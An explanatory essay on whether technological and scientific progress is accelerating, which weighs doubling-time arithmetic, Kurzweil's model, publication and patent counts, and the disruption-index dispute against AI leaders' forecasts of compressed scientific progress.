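# Is Technological Change Speeding Up? Measured Growth of Knowledge and Predictions of AI-Driven Acceleration

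## What it means for technological change to speed up

Accelerating change is the idea that technology and knowledge advance faster and faster. In 1910 the architect Daniel Burnham told a town-planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated" in fifty years, and he expected the next two generations to get results that would stagger his own generation. Inventors, economists and computer scientists have since tried to measure this acceleration. Some heads of AI companies now expect artificial intelligence to accomplish a century of research in a decade, while a number of economists, looking at much of the same history, think that progress has slowed. They disagree about the evidence, but they also often mean different things by "faster".

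### Three meanings of "faster than ever"

Someone who says that a library that never discards books is growing faster than ever could mean one of three things. They could mean that it bought more books this year than in any previous year, that its growth rate (the percentage by which the collection grows in a year) is higher than it used to be, or that its growth rate keeps rising every year. Strictly speaking, acceleration is a rise in the growth rate, so a record number of new books does not by itself show acceleration.

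The doubling time makes the difference easy to see. A stock that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^T times as large after T years. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for T gives the doubling time:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

For growth of 4.1% a year, the formula gives a doubling time of about 17.3 years. A library of 100,000 books growing at this rate adds 4,100 in the first year. One doubling later it owns 200,000 and adds 8,200 a year, and after another doubling it adds 16,400. Each year it adds more books than in any previous year, and at any time about half of the collection has arrived within the last 17.3 years. This growth is exponential, but it isn't accelerating, because the growth rate stays at 4.1% throughout.

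People living through growth are bad at judging whether it is speeding up. *Doubling Time* (2000), an essay on the website of the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, gives the example of algae that double every day on a lake. On any day, half of the algae are new since the day before, and the increase is larger than on any earlier day, although the growth rate never changes. Burnham's audience could likewise have had the impression that growth in their time was unprecedented even if its rate was constant.

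If the library's growth rate rises once, from 4.1% to 8.2%, and stays there, the doubling time drops from 17.3 years to 8.8 and stays there too. On a logarithmic chart, where equal percentage changes take up equal height, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and this case is a straight line that gets steeper once.

A growth rate that keeps rising bends the line upwards. The extreme case is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the stock. Suppose the library grows at 4.1% a year (compounding continuously) when it has 100,000 books, at 8.2% when it has 200,000, and at 16.4% when it has 400,000. The first doubling takes 12.2 years, the next 6.1 and the next 3.0, and the library would become infinitely large after 24.4 years. Since no real library can do that, its growth must depart from the curve before then. A forecaster who uses a hyperbolic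 curve therefore also has to judge when this will happen, using something other than the curve itself.

The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose that the general level of technology rises by 1% a year. AI might raise that level by an extra 10% over five years and then add nothing further. Growth would run at about 2.9% for those five years and then return to 1%, leaving technology permanently about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. AI might instead raise growth to 3% permanently, which would cut the doubling time from 70 years to 23. A third possibility is that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. These are very different futures, but the first five years of data might look much the same in all three.

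### Fuller's curve and the twelve-hour figure

Popular writers usually support the claim that knowledge is exploding with the "knowledge doubling curve", which they credit to the American architect and inventor Buckminster Fuller. In the version in Industry Tap's short web article *Knowledge Doubling Curve*, human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. According to the article, it now doubles every 13 months, and IBM expects the "internet of things" to shorten that to 12 hours. The article cites no sources for these claims.

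A more detailed series goes back to the economist Georges Anderla, who wrote a 1973 study of information for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. According to WordDisk's *Georges Anderla*, he took everything known in the year 1 as one unit and dated each doubling after that. Overweening Generalist's *Robert Anton Wilson's "Jumping Jesus Phenomenon"* (2016) traces the numbers from Anderla to Alvin Silverstein's 1979 book about conquering death, and then to the novelist Robert Anton Wilson, who renamed the unit a "Jesus". Other sources attribute the early dates to Fuller. The last column below applies the doubling-time formula to Anderla's dates.

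| Year | Units of knowledge | Years for this doubling | Implied growth rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 1500 | 2 | 1,500 | 0.05% |
| 1750 | 4 | 250 | 0.3% |
| 1900 | 8 | 150 | 0.5% |
| 1950 | 16 | 50 | 1.4% |
| 1960 | 32 | 10 | 7.2% |
| 1967 | 64 | 7 | 10.4% |
| 1973 | 128 | 6 | 12.2% |

If these dates were measurements, they would show the strongest kind of acceleration, a growth rate that rises at every step. But showing that something has doubled requires measuring it the same way at the start and the end, and nobody counted what humanity knew in the year 1 or in 1500. Silverstein called the first unit arbitrary. That wouldn't matter if the ratios between the dates came from a count, but for most of this table it is hard to see what could have been counted.

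The competing versions also give different doubling times. Around 1950, the figure is 25 years in Industry Tap's account of Fuller and 50 years in Anderla's series. In March 1998, two newspapers gave estimates ten days apart for the doubling time of human knowledge, one of ten years and the other of five.

The twelve-hour figure is easier to trace. It appears to start with IBM's *The toxic terabyte* (2006), a white paper which projected that four years later "the world's information base" would be doubling every 11 hours. IBM gave no source or method. The next sentence of the paper makes clear that the "information base" meant the global stock of digital data. The paper was also a sales document for data-management services, and it argued that companies keep too much useless data. One of its examples is an e-mail with a large attachment and many recipients. Sending such an e-mail to fifty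 colleagues may add fifty copies of the attachment to the stock of data, but it adds no more to anyone's knowledge than a single copy would.

Later retellings changed the subject of IBM's projection to knowledge. Dikian (2011) reported it under the title *Knowledge Doubling Every 11 Hours*. *Marc My Words*, a Learning Guild column for people who design workplace training, puts the doubling time for knowledge at 11 to 12 hours by 2020, ten years after IBM's date, and presents this as an extension of Fuller's curve. Industry Tap attributes the doubling to the internet of things, which IBM's paper does not mention.

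The projection was also wrong about data. In June 2011, after IBM's date had passed, the storage company EMC (2011) announced that a study it had sponsored, by the market research firm IDC, had found that the world's information was more than doubling every two years. A doubling time of two years is about 1,600 times as long as 11 hours. Information also could not have kept doubling every 11 hours. That rate amounts to nearly 800 doublings a year, which would multiply the total by a number with about 240 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has roughly 80.

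### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made a more careful case in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage uses the methods that the previous stage produced, so the pace picks up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, which speeds up growth further. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil's main example is computing, where he counts integrated circuits as the fifth method to sustain the trend.

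He writes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. Counting each of the ten decades at the pace it reaches by its end roughly reproduces this figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Kurzweil's rate of progress is an amount per year, though, and a yearly amount that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth. The stock of technology ends up growing at a constant 7.2% a year. The 20,000 years of progress therefore require no acceleration in the strict sense. Like the library's record purchases, they result from growth at a constant percentage, but at a higher rate and over a century.

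Kurzweil goes further and claims that the growth rate itself has risen. He plotted computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He built a model to match this pattern in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In the model, W is the world's knowledge about making computers and V is the power of computation.

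- Computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = c₂V. Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is plain exponential growth.
- Kurzweil then adds the resources that people devote to computation, N, and lets them grow exponentially too, N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, so its growth rate is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth.
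- If instead dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic and W becomes infinite at a finite date.

Kurzweil prefers the double exponential because, he writes, it fits his data and infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. The choice matters for his best-known prediction, the Singularity, which he dates to 2045 and describes as a merging of human and machine intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, explains that the name comes from the term for a point where a function breaks down, usually because it has gone towards infinity, and that the function here is the rate of progress. But in Kurzweil's own account, growth stays finite and only looks infinite to people who can't keep up with it.

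A weakness of the model is that it assumes much of its conclusion. The growth rate rises only if N is included, so the acceleration depends on assuming that people will keep putting exponentially growing resources into computing. The equations also assume that advances get no harder to find as the easy ones run out. The model is based on measurements of the prices and speeds of computers. Kurzweil has no direct measurement of W, and computing may well be an unusual technology.

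Kurzweil's evidence for technology in general is a list of milestones. *Merging of Mind and Machine*, his article in Scientific American, states the principle that as order increases exponentially, "the time between salient events grows shorter". The first cells took billions of years, the big steps of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by the year 1000 a major shift took only a century or two. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plotted the time from each such event to the next against the event's age, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line that falls towards zero as it nears the present.

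The problem is that a person chose the events. There is no unit in which the wheel and the World Wide Web each count as one, and people remember recent things in more detail than old ones. A historian who picked one milestone from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to ten years ago would get a perfectly straight line, because every gap would be nine-tenths of the event's age. The chart's layout also makes recent gaps short, since an event that happened 500 years ago can't have a successor on the list more than 500 years later. Someone who had drawn the chart in 1900, choosing events the same way, would have seen the gaps shrink towards nothing in 1900.

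Kurzweil answered this objection in the same book by plotting fifteen lists of key events from different compilers, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. These lists show much the same line. I think that is a fair answer to the charge that he personally picked events to fit.

It does less to address the fact that all fifteen compilers look back from the same century and know the most recent history best.

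### The claim that progress has slowed

Cowen and Southwood (2019), by contrast, found "good and also wide-ranging evidence" of a slowdown in science (quoted in Ricochet's *If the Rate of Scientific Progress Is Slowing, America Must Step Up*). Their paper, *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, surveyed the available measures, from productivity statistics to crop yields and life expectancy. One of its starting points is the economist Robert Gordon's observation that the US economy grew by 3.2% a year from 1970 to 2006 and by 1.4% a year from 2006 to 2016.

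Their explanation, one hypothesis among several they offer, is that growth sped up because of general purpose technologies, which are breakthroughs that many later inventions build on. Fossil fuels and powerful machines led to electrification, the car and much else. Once a country has wired nearly every home, the next advance in heating and lighting matters less, and growth falls back. This is again a one-off jump in the level of technology, but spread over more than a century. They also report a rival view that the real breakthrough was a general habit of tinkering, since industries with no link to fossil fuels, such as watchmaking, improved a great deal in the same period.

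Cowen and Southwood's findings are more mixed than the headline suggests. Many of their per-person measures are slowing, while measures of the total tend to do well. World output rose from well under $10 trillion in 1965 to over $80 trillion, and its recent growth of 3 to 4% a year is faster than any plausible rate for earlier centuries. So they find that world totals have grown at a higher rate, as well as by larger amounts, at least until the 2008 financial crisis. A good part of that growth is catch-up, with China and India adopting techniques that already existed elsewhere. Whether it counts as technological progress depends on whether one means the best technology anywhere or the technology the average person uses. The best technology anywhere seems more relevant to forecasts about AI-driven research, and the case for a slowdown is stronger there.

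### The predictions at stake

The heads of the leading AI companies predict that progress will speed up sharply. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the most specific forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, he predicts that AI-enabled biology and medicine will compress the progress human biologists would have made over the next 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century", and the 5 to 10 years begin only once powerful AI exists (*Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further.

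*Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026), by the MIT research group FutureTech, presents two similar predictions alongside his. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects a "golden era for scientific discovery" within ten years, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI to help fix the climate, establish a space colony and discover "all of physics". FutureTech thinks they are right about the direction of change but is ambivalent about its size. Neither Hassabis nor Altman gives a rate, so growth statistics can do little to confirm or refute their predictions.

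Amodei's forecast implies that biomedical research would move at roughly ten times its normal pace. He was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. The forecast is compatible with two kinds of acceleration. Powerful AI might work through a backlog of discoveries, after which the pace drops back, and the result would be a one-time jump in the level of knowledge. If research instead stays at ten times its old pace, the growth rate has risen permanently. Neither case requires progress to keep accelerating itself, so evidence against a Kurzweil-style Singularity is not automatically evidence against Amodei's forecast. His baseline is also hard to establish, because nobody can observe what human biologists would have done by 2100 without AI. If Cowen and Southwood are right about the slowdown, a century of that progress may amount to less than the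 last century's did.

### From research effort to output per worker

Much of the confusion comes from measuring different stages of the same process. Societies put people and money into research. Researchers write papers, some papers contain new ideas, some ideas lead to better technologies, and better technologies let each worker produce more. Any of these can grow quickly while the next barely grows.

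*Science is getting harder* describes the work of the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, who found that it takes more and more research effort to keep technologies improving at their present rates. One of their cases is crop yields, which, according to the OECD's summary, have kept growing only because agricultural research expanded substantially. The number of researchers has therefore grown rapidly while yields have followed a steady trend at best.

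An idea can also fail to become a technology that anyone uses. Cowen and Southwood contrast Leonardo da Vinci's 1485 drawing of a flapping flying machine, which had essentially no effect on society, with the heavier mouldboard plough, a less exciting invention that raised harvests across northern Europe. Useful technologies also take time to spread. Cowen and Southwood report that the spindle, invented in 1779, took 130 years on average to reach other countries, while the internet took six. A burst of new ideas may therefore raise output per worker soon afterwards, decades later, or only in the few industries that can use them.

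## Counting papers and patents

Nobody can count knowledge directly, so researchers mostly measure the growth of science by counting publications. The physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price pioneered this approach in the 1950s and 1960s. He studied the papers in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* and the references in the 1961 edition of the Science Citation Index, a record of which papers cite each other. Price concluded that science grows exponentially and doubles every 10 to 15 years, or roughly 5 to 7% a year.

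Price did not expect exponential growth to last. Research needs people and money, which are limited, so he thought growth would follow an S-curve that starts out exponential and then levels off. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, recount that he warned of a "scientific doomsday", with fewer discoveries and economic damage on the scale of the Great Depression. Growth has not leveled off yet, and by their count scientists now publish over 3.5 million papers a year in science, engineering and health. But Price may have been wrong only about the date, since an S-curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend.

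### Growth rates since the seventeenth century

Wars, depressions and new universities make it unlikely that growth over three centuries follows a single straight line on a logarithmic chart. Segmented regression therefore fits several straight lines, joined end to end, to the logarithm of the counts. A computer, rather than the researcher, chooses the years where the lines meet by trying many possibilities and keeping those that bring the lines closest to the data. If each line is steeper than the one before, growth has accelerated.

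*Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann and Mutz, 2014) estimates how fast scientific output has grown since 1650. No database contains everything scientists have published since then, so the paper counts references to works from each year. It uses the 756 million references in 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 in the Web of Science, a selective index of journals. The number of references to works from 1850, for example, stands in for the amount published in 1850. By this measure, output grew by less than 1% a year until the middle of the eighteenth century, by 2 to 3% until the period between the world wars, and by 8 to 9% after that.

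A second study, *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020), counted the publications themselves. It combined the Web of Science with three broader databases, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Dimensions, the last of which goes back to 1665. A single line fitted to all the data gives growth of 4.1% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years, the same as for the imaginary library in the previous section. However, several lines fit the data much better than one.

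| Counted items | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| References, by year of the cited work | 1650–1753 | 0.45% | 156 |
| | 1753–1926 | 2.35% | 30 |
| | 1926–2001 | 8.13% | 9 |
| Publications, as a running total | to 1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 |
| | 1809–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 |
| | 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 |
| | 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 |

The references show growth that more than triples at each step. The publications show growth that rises, falls and rises again.

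### Why the two methods disagree

Scientists cite recent work more than old work, so counting references makes the literature appear to grow faster than it does. If the number of papers grows by 3% a year and each paper loses 5% of its citations with every year of age, the number of references to each publication year grows by 8.4% a year (1.03 / 0.95 − 1). Bornmann and Mutz acknowledge that this bias exaggerates their growth rates. The bias could also produce some of the apparent acceleration. If scientists keep citing a few eighteenth-century classics at a steady rate, it inflates growth much more for recent decades than for early ones, so growth appears to accelerate even when the literature grows steadily.

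They also counted the papers in the Web of Science directly, and these grew by only 2.96% a year between 1980 and 2012, well below the 8%. The index had about 700,000 papers for 1980. At 8% a year, it would have had over 8 million for 2012, but it had fewer than 1.9 million. The higher figure still appears in popular accounts of science. Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, put the growth in the number of published articles since 1980 at 8 to 9% a year and call it an acceleration. That range matches the growth of the cited references and is nearly three times that of the indexed papers.

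The second study is biased in the opposite direction because it uses running totals, which exaggerate growth near the start of a series, when the total is still small. If a field publishes 100 papers every year, a year's papers add 10% to the total after ten years but only 1% after a hundred. Bornmann and colleagues dropped the first five years of each series, which removes only the worst of this bias. They also had to estimate earlier values statistically for three of the four databases, which start in 1800 or later. Some results for the early period are hard to believe. In a supplement, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz report that the literature of the physical and technical sciences doubled about every three years between 1793 and 1809, and they have no tested explanation for it.

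The period since 1952 matters most for claims about accelerating science, and the running totals are more reliable for those years. Growth was faster than in the previous seventy years, but so close to the rate for 1809–1881 that the difference could be due to chance. A single straight line fits the recent period well. When one more segment was added to the model, the best fit placed it at the Second World War rather than in any recent decade. In a separate analysis of Britain, growth slowed from 8.65% a year between 1959 and 1983 to 6.42% afterwards. On this evidence, the literature has grown exponentially since the middle of the twentieth century, and its growth rate has not risen further.

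The gap between growth of about 5% in the four databases and 3% in the Web of Science alone may come partly from fast growth in the decades just after 1952, which the shorter series misses. Coverage matters too, because a database also grows when its owner adds journals that already existed. Michels and Schmoch, whom Bornmann and Mutz cite, separated growth in science from broader journal coverage in the Web of Science between 2000 and 2008. The number of articles rose by 34%, but only half of that reflected growth in science. Without the broader coverage, growth would have been about 2% a year instead of 3.7%.

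More recent figures are higher. *More, More, More! The Strain on Scientific Publishing* (2024), from NISO, an American standards body for publishing and libraries, reports that the number of articles in Scopus and the Web of Science was about 47% higher in 2022 than in 2016, which is growth of 6.6% a year. If that rate lasted, it would mean that growth had sped up, but six years is a short time in a record of three centuries. The World Bank series of articles per million people, which Our World in Data (2026) updated in February, still ends in 2022, so official statistics won't soon show whether the faster growth has continued.

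### Papers per researcher

The number of papers can grow because there are more researchers or because each researcher publishes more. Growth in papers per researcher may have little to do with knowledge. *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025), a feature in Nature, reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that papers per researcher roughly doubled worldwide between 1996 and 2023. This works out at about 2.6% a year. If the total number of papers grew by about 5% a year over the same period, around half of the growth came from more papers per researcher.

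An earlier paper that Larivière co-wrote seems to show the reverse. *Researchers' Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) examined the early careers of more than 40,000 researchers. Researchers' names were appearing on more papers, but the number of co-authors had also risen. If two chemists who each write two papers a year alone put both names on all four, each has four papers a year on her CV, but chemistry still has four in total. Once Fanelli and Larivière adjusted for this, the publication rate had not risen overall, and had mostly declined.

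If Larivière divided all papers by all researchers, shared authorship cannot explain the later doubling, because a paper with ten authors still counts once. The older finding also covers only scientists who published at least twice in their first fifteen years, over more than a century, while the newer one covers all researchers since 1996. Both are compatible with a publication rate per researcher that changed little for most of the twentieth century and then climbed. How steeply it climbed is less certain, because researchers are harder to count than papers.

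Scientists have talked about the pressure to "publish or perish" since at least 1942 (Plume and van Weijen, 2014). One response is "salami slicing", which means dividing research into the smallest units that a journal will accept. A group that reports one experiment in three papers instead of one triples its output without learning anything more. Publishers also profit from volume. According to the University of Exeter, around half of the recent growth in papers came from large traditional publishers, which increased their yearly output by roughly 61% between 2013 and 2022. Newer open-access companies supplied the rest, helped by special issues that publish papers faster.

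At the extreme, some authors publish more than one paper a week. *Evolving patterns of extreme publishing behavior across science* identifies at least 3,191 people who published more than 60 full papers in a single year between 2000 and 2022. Some may be that productive, while others may owe their totals to colleagues who add their names as a favour or to large collaborations that list every member on every paper. Language models now also make writing easier, and scientists who use them publish more.

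### Patent applications

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years. Patents are closer to technology than papers are, and the totals are more up to date. WIPO (2026), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counted a record 3.9 million applications in 2025, up 6% from 2024, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. Applicants from China filed 1.9 million of them (Xinhua, *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads*, 2026). China also accounted for about 113,000 of the 224,000 applications added since 2024 (WAM, *Global patent applications hit record high in 2025*, 2026).

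A year earlier, WIPO's *Patents highlights* had described the long rise in applications as a sign of the "accelerating pace of innovation worldwide". WIPO's own figures show that the yearly total kept setting records, but its growth slowed. Applications rose by around 8% a year between 2010 and 2014, from just under 2 million to about 2.7 million, and then by only a little over 3% a year to reach 3.7 million in 2024.

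Patent applications also outnumber inventions. A patent is valid only in the territory of the office that grants it, so a company that wants protection in five countries may file five applications for one invention. WIPO corrects for this by grouping applications for the same invention into patent families. The number of new families rose from 950,000 in 2008 to 2.17 million in 2022, or about 6% a year. All of the growth came from Chinese applicants, whose new families rose from around 166,000 to 1.5 million, while those from the rest of the world fell from about 780,000 to 670,000.

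China's research has expanded, but its patent total reflects a habit of filing at home. Applicants file 96.7% of Chinese patent families at a single office. This is partly because China is a large market, but filing abroad is also expensive, so companies tend to do it only for inventions they consider valuable. The Patent Cooperation Treaty lets applicants start seeking patents in many countries with one international application. WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026) reports about 275,900 of these applications in 2025, with average growth of 0.1% a year from 2020 to 2025. If international applications are the better guide to valuable inventions, there has been almost no growth in five years and no sign of acceleration.

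Governments can change the number of applications without changing the number of good ideas. Applications from India rose by 37.5% in 2025, which TRT Haber's *Dünya Fikri Mülkiyet Örgütü* attributes partly to lower fees for start-ups, small businesses, universities and individuals, as well as to economic growth and more spending on research. Policy can also reduce the number of applications. Chinese applications to protect industrial designs, a separate right that covers a product's appearance, fell by 8.2% in 2025. IOL's *Milhões de pedidos de patentes num só ano* reports WIPO's explanation that national policy no longer prioritized volume.

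AI has also started to affect patent counts. According to IOL, patent offices in Britain, Australia and elsewhere told WIPO that many of their 2025 applications came from individuals who had no lawyer and had apparently used AI drafting tools. WIPO cautioned that this may reflect new ways of using the patent system rather than more investment in innovation. Its chief economist, Carsten Fink, welcomed the easier access but wondered how many of the new applications are speculative or of lower quality. All of these problems also affect studies that divide patents by research spending to see whether research is getting harder.

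### From a count to knowledge

The amount of new knowledge that scientists publish in a year is the number of papers multiplied by the average amount of new knowledge in each. If the number of papers grows by 5% a year and the average stays the same, the yearly amount of new knowledge also grows by 5%. If the average falls by about 5% a year, scientists add the same amount every year, and total knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year. The number of papers is the same in both cases. Bornmann and Mutz say of their own work that it is unclear whether more publications mean more "actionable knowledge".

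Paper counts can misrepresent how fast knowledge is growing. Publications dipped during the Second World War, but Bornmann and colleagues point out that research continued in secret, possibly with even more vigour, and may have led to some of the discoveries that followed. Someone relying on the count would have seen science slow down during the years that produced the atomic bomb. AI could create the opposite error. If papers took a tenth of the effort to write, biologists might publish ten times as many without coming any closer to the century of progress in a decade that Amodei predicts. Paper counts are still good evidence that research activity has grown exponentially for a very long time. To estimate how much new knowledge the average paper adds, researchers have to look at what papers contain and how later papers cite them.

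## Measuring how much new knowledge papers contain

Researchers have tried to estimate how much new knowledge papers contain from the words in their titles, the turnover among the best-known papers, scientists' opinions and, most often, citation patterns.

### Concepts, classics and Nobel prizes

In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević counted concepts in the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, going back to 1886 in astronomy. A program split the titles into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and she counted how many different phrases appeared in each batch of 10,000 phrases, or about 3,000 articles. The batches have to be the same size because a larger set of titles contains more different phrases, so comparing whole years would mostly measure the growth in the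 number of papers.

If 10,000 phrases from a field's articles in 1960 include 6,000 different ones, and 10,000 phrases from 2000 include 7,000, the field covered a wider range of topics per article in 2000. Milojević found that the number of different phrases in a fixed-size sample did not necessarily grow in the same periods as the number of papers. She also found that articles by large teams cover a significantly narrower range of topics than the same number of articles by small teams.

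The main weakness is that the measure captures variety rather than novelty. A phrase counts whether scientists coined it last year or a century ago, and two names for the same idea count twice. A field could also learn a lot about a single protein without raising the count. Milojević herself does not equate the number of concepts with knowledge. *Freshness and Informativity Weighted Cognitive Extent* (2024) revises the measure to give more weight to recent and informative concepts. This should reduce the problem with old phrases, but it should not help the measure detect new findings about the same protein.

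Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, instead asked how easily new papers displace old ones. If a field keeps making fundamental advances, the list of its most-cited papers should change often. They analysed 90 million papers and found that as a field publishes more papers per year, the list changes less and new papers are less likely to get onto it. One explanation is that researchers can't read all the new papers, so they rely on the works that everyone already knows. In a response, *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field describes the result as ossification and sees the same problem in immunology.

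But a list of citations shows which works scientists mention, and they may cite a classic method out of habit for decades while the rest of the field changes. A stable list could also mean that a field got its foundations right early. If Chu and Evans are right about the cause, though, extra papers can slow a field down, and AI that makes papers easier to write could do harm even if each paper were sound.

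For a 2018 article in The Atlantic, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field was more important. They repeated this for many pairs and scored each decade by how likely its discoveries were to be chosen over those from other decades. Physicists rated the 1910s through the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, above most of what came later. In chemistry and medicine, the later decades did slightly better than the earlier ones. Because the number of scientists had grown enormously, Collison and Nielsen concluded that scientists were achieving much less for their effort.

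Their survey compares only the best discoveries. The Nobel committees give out about the same number of prizes every year, so a decade with three times as many good discoveries would not score any higher if the winners were equally impressive. Scientists have also had more time to recognize the importance of older discoveries. The survey stopped at the 1980s because too few later discoveries had won a prize, so it doesn't cover the last three decades.

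### The disruption index

Surveys can cover a few hundred discoveries, but the disruption index, or CD index, uses citations to automatically score the tens of millions of papers in databases. It rests on the assumption that authors stop citing old work once a new paper has made it obsolete. A study counts as disruptive if later papers cite it but not the works in its reference list. If they cite it together with those works, it counts as consolidating, meaning it strengthens or extends earlier work. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, gives the example of a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies and encourages more research of the same kind.

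To score a paper, one sorts the later papers, usually those from the next five years, into three groups:

- F is the number of papers that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

The index is then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1, when every later paper falls into group B, to 1, when every later paper falls into group F. If F = 6, B = 2 and R = 4, the score is (6 − 2) / 12 = 0.33, so the paper is moderately disruptive.

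The score also depends on things that have little to do with the paper's content. The table shows how the same paper's score differs when only the surrounding citations, or the records of those citations, change.

| Case | F | B | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| One of the references is famous, and 30 more papers cite it | 6 | 2 | 34 | 0.10 |
| Three of the six papers in F cite one of the references as well | 3 | 5 | 4 | −0.17 |
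| The database has lost the paper's references | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last case turned out to matter most. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so B and R are both zero. The formula becomes F / F, which gives the paper the highest possible score even if only one later paper cites it. If nobody cites it, the index is undefined.

In a 2023 article in Nature, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences and from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences. The average for patents also fell steeply between 1980 and 2010. Park, Leahey and Funk thought that changes in citation practices were unlikely to explain the trend, and suggested that it may reflect "a fundamental shift in the nature of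 science and technology" (quoted in Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*). More than 300 news outlets covered the article, and it came up in US congressional hearings.

### The missing references

Vincent Holst, a doctoral student in Brussels, discovered that the article's charts of the scores left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, because a bug in the plotting software had dropped the highest values. The calculations still included them. In a 2024 preprint, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that these works accounted for most of the reported decline.

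They make up only 4.3% of the papers from the Web of Science, but because each scores 1, they add 0.043 to the average. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, the reply by the original authors, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), reports an average score of 0.040, so these papers can account for all of it.

Holst and his colleagues could not get the Web of Science records, which are not open, so they checked the references in SciSciNet, a free database of almost 40 million papers. There, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no references on record. The share of such papers fell over the decades in a curve that closely matched the reported decline in disruption. Once they removed records without references, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. They also added one yes-or-no variable, whether a record has any references, to the original study's statistical model. This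 raised the share of the variation in paper scores that the model explained from 15% to 95%.

A paper with no recorded references could still be pioneering work that had nothing to cite. To check, Holst and colleagues randomly sampled 100 papers and 100 patents with a score of 1 and no recorded references, and looked up the original documents. They found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Most of these high scores therefore came from incomplete database entries, and the average fell partly because record-keeping improved.

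### The authors' reply

Park and colleagues say they deliberately included works without references. Several founding patents of biotechnology, including one on monoclonal antibodies, cite no earlier patents, and leaving them out would exclude the kind of disruptive work the study was meant to measure. This is a reasonable point about those patents, but the hand check suggests that such patents are rare exceptions.

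Park and colleagues' stronger argument uses their critics' model, which estimates the change over time while holding other factors constant, including whether a record has references. The predicted score still falls by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. Both declines are statistically significant, but almost any change would be in a sample of more than 22 million papers, so the size of the decline matters more. Park and colleagues compare the decline for papers with the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, which scores 0.131 on average. A rise of 0.082 would move a paper from the middle of the ranking to the 93rd percentile.

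However, 0.082 is small compared with the original finding. The raw averages fell by 0.36 in the physical sciences and 0.48 in the social sciences, so only about a fifth of the decline is left. The model also adjusts for other changes, such as longer reference lists, so missing references may not explain all of the difference. VUB, Holst's university, announced that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, the business school where Park works, announced that the decline remains and is large. Both descriptions can be roughly right, because most papers score so close to zero that even a small change in score moves a paper past a great many others.

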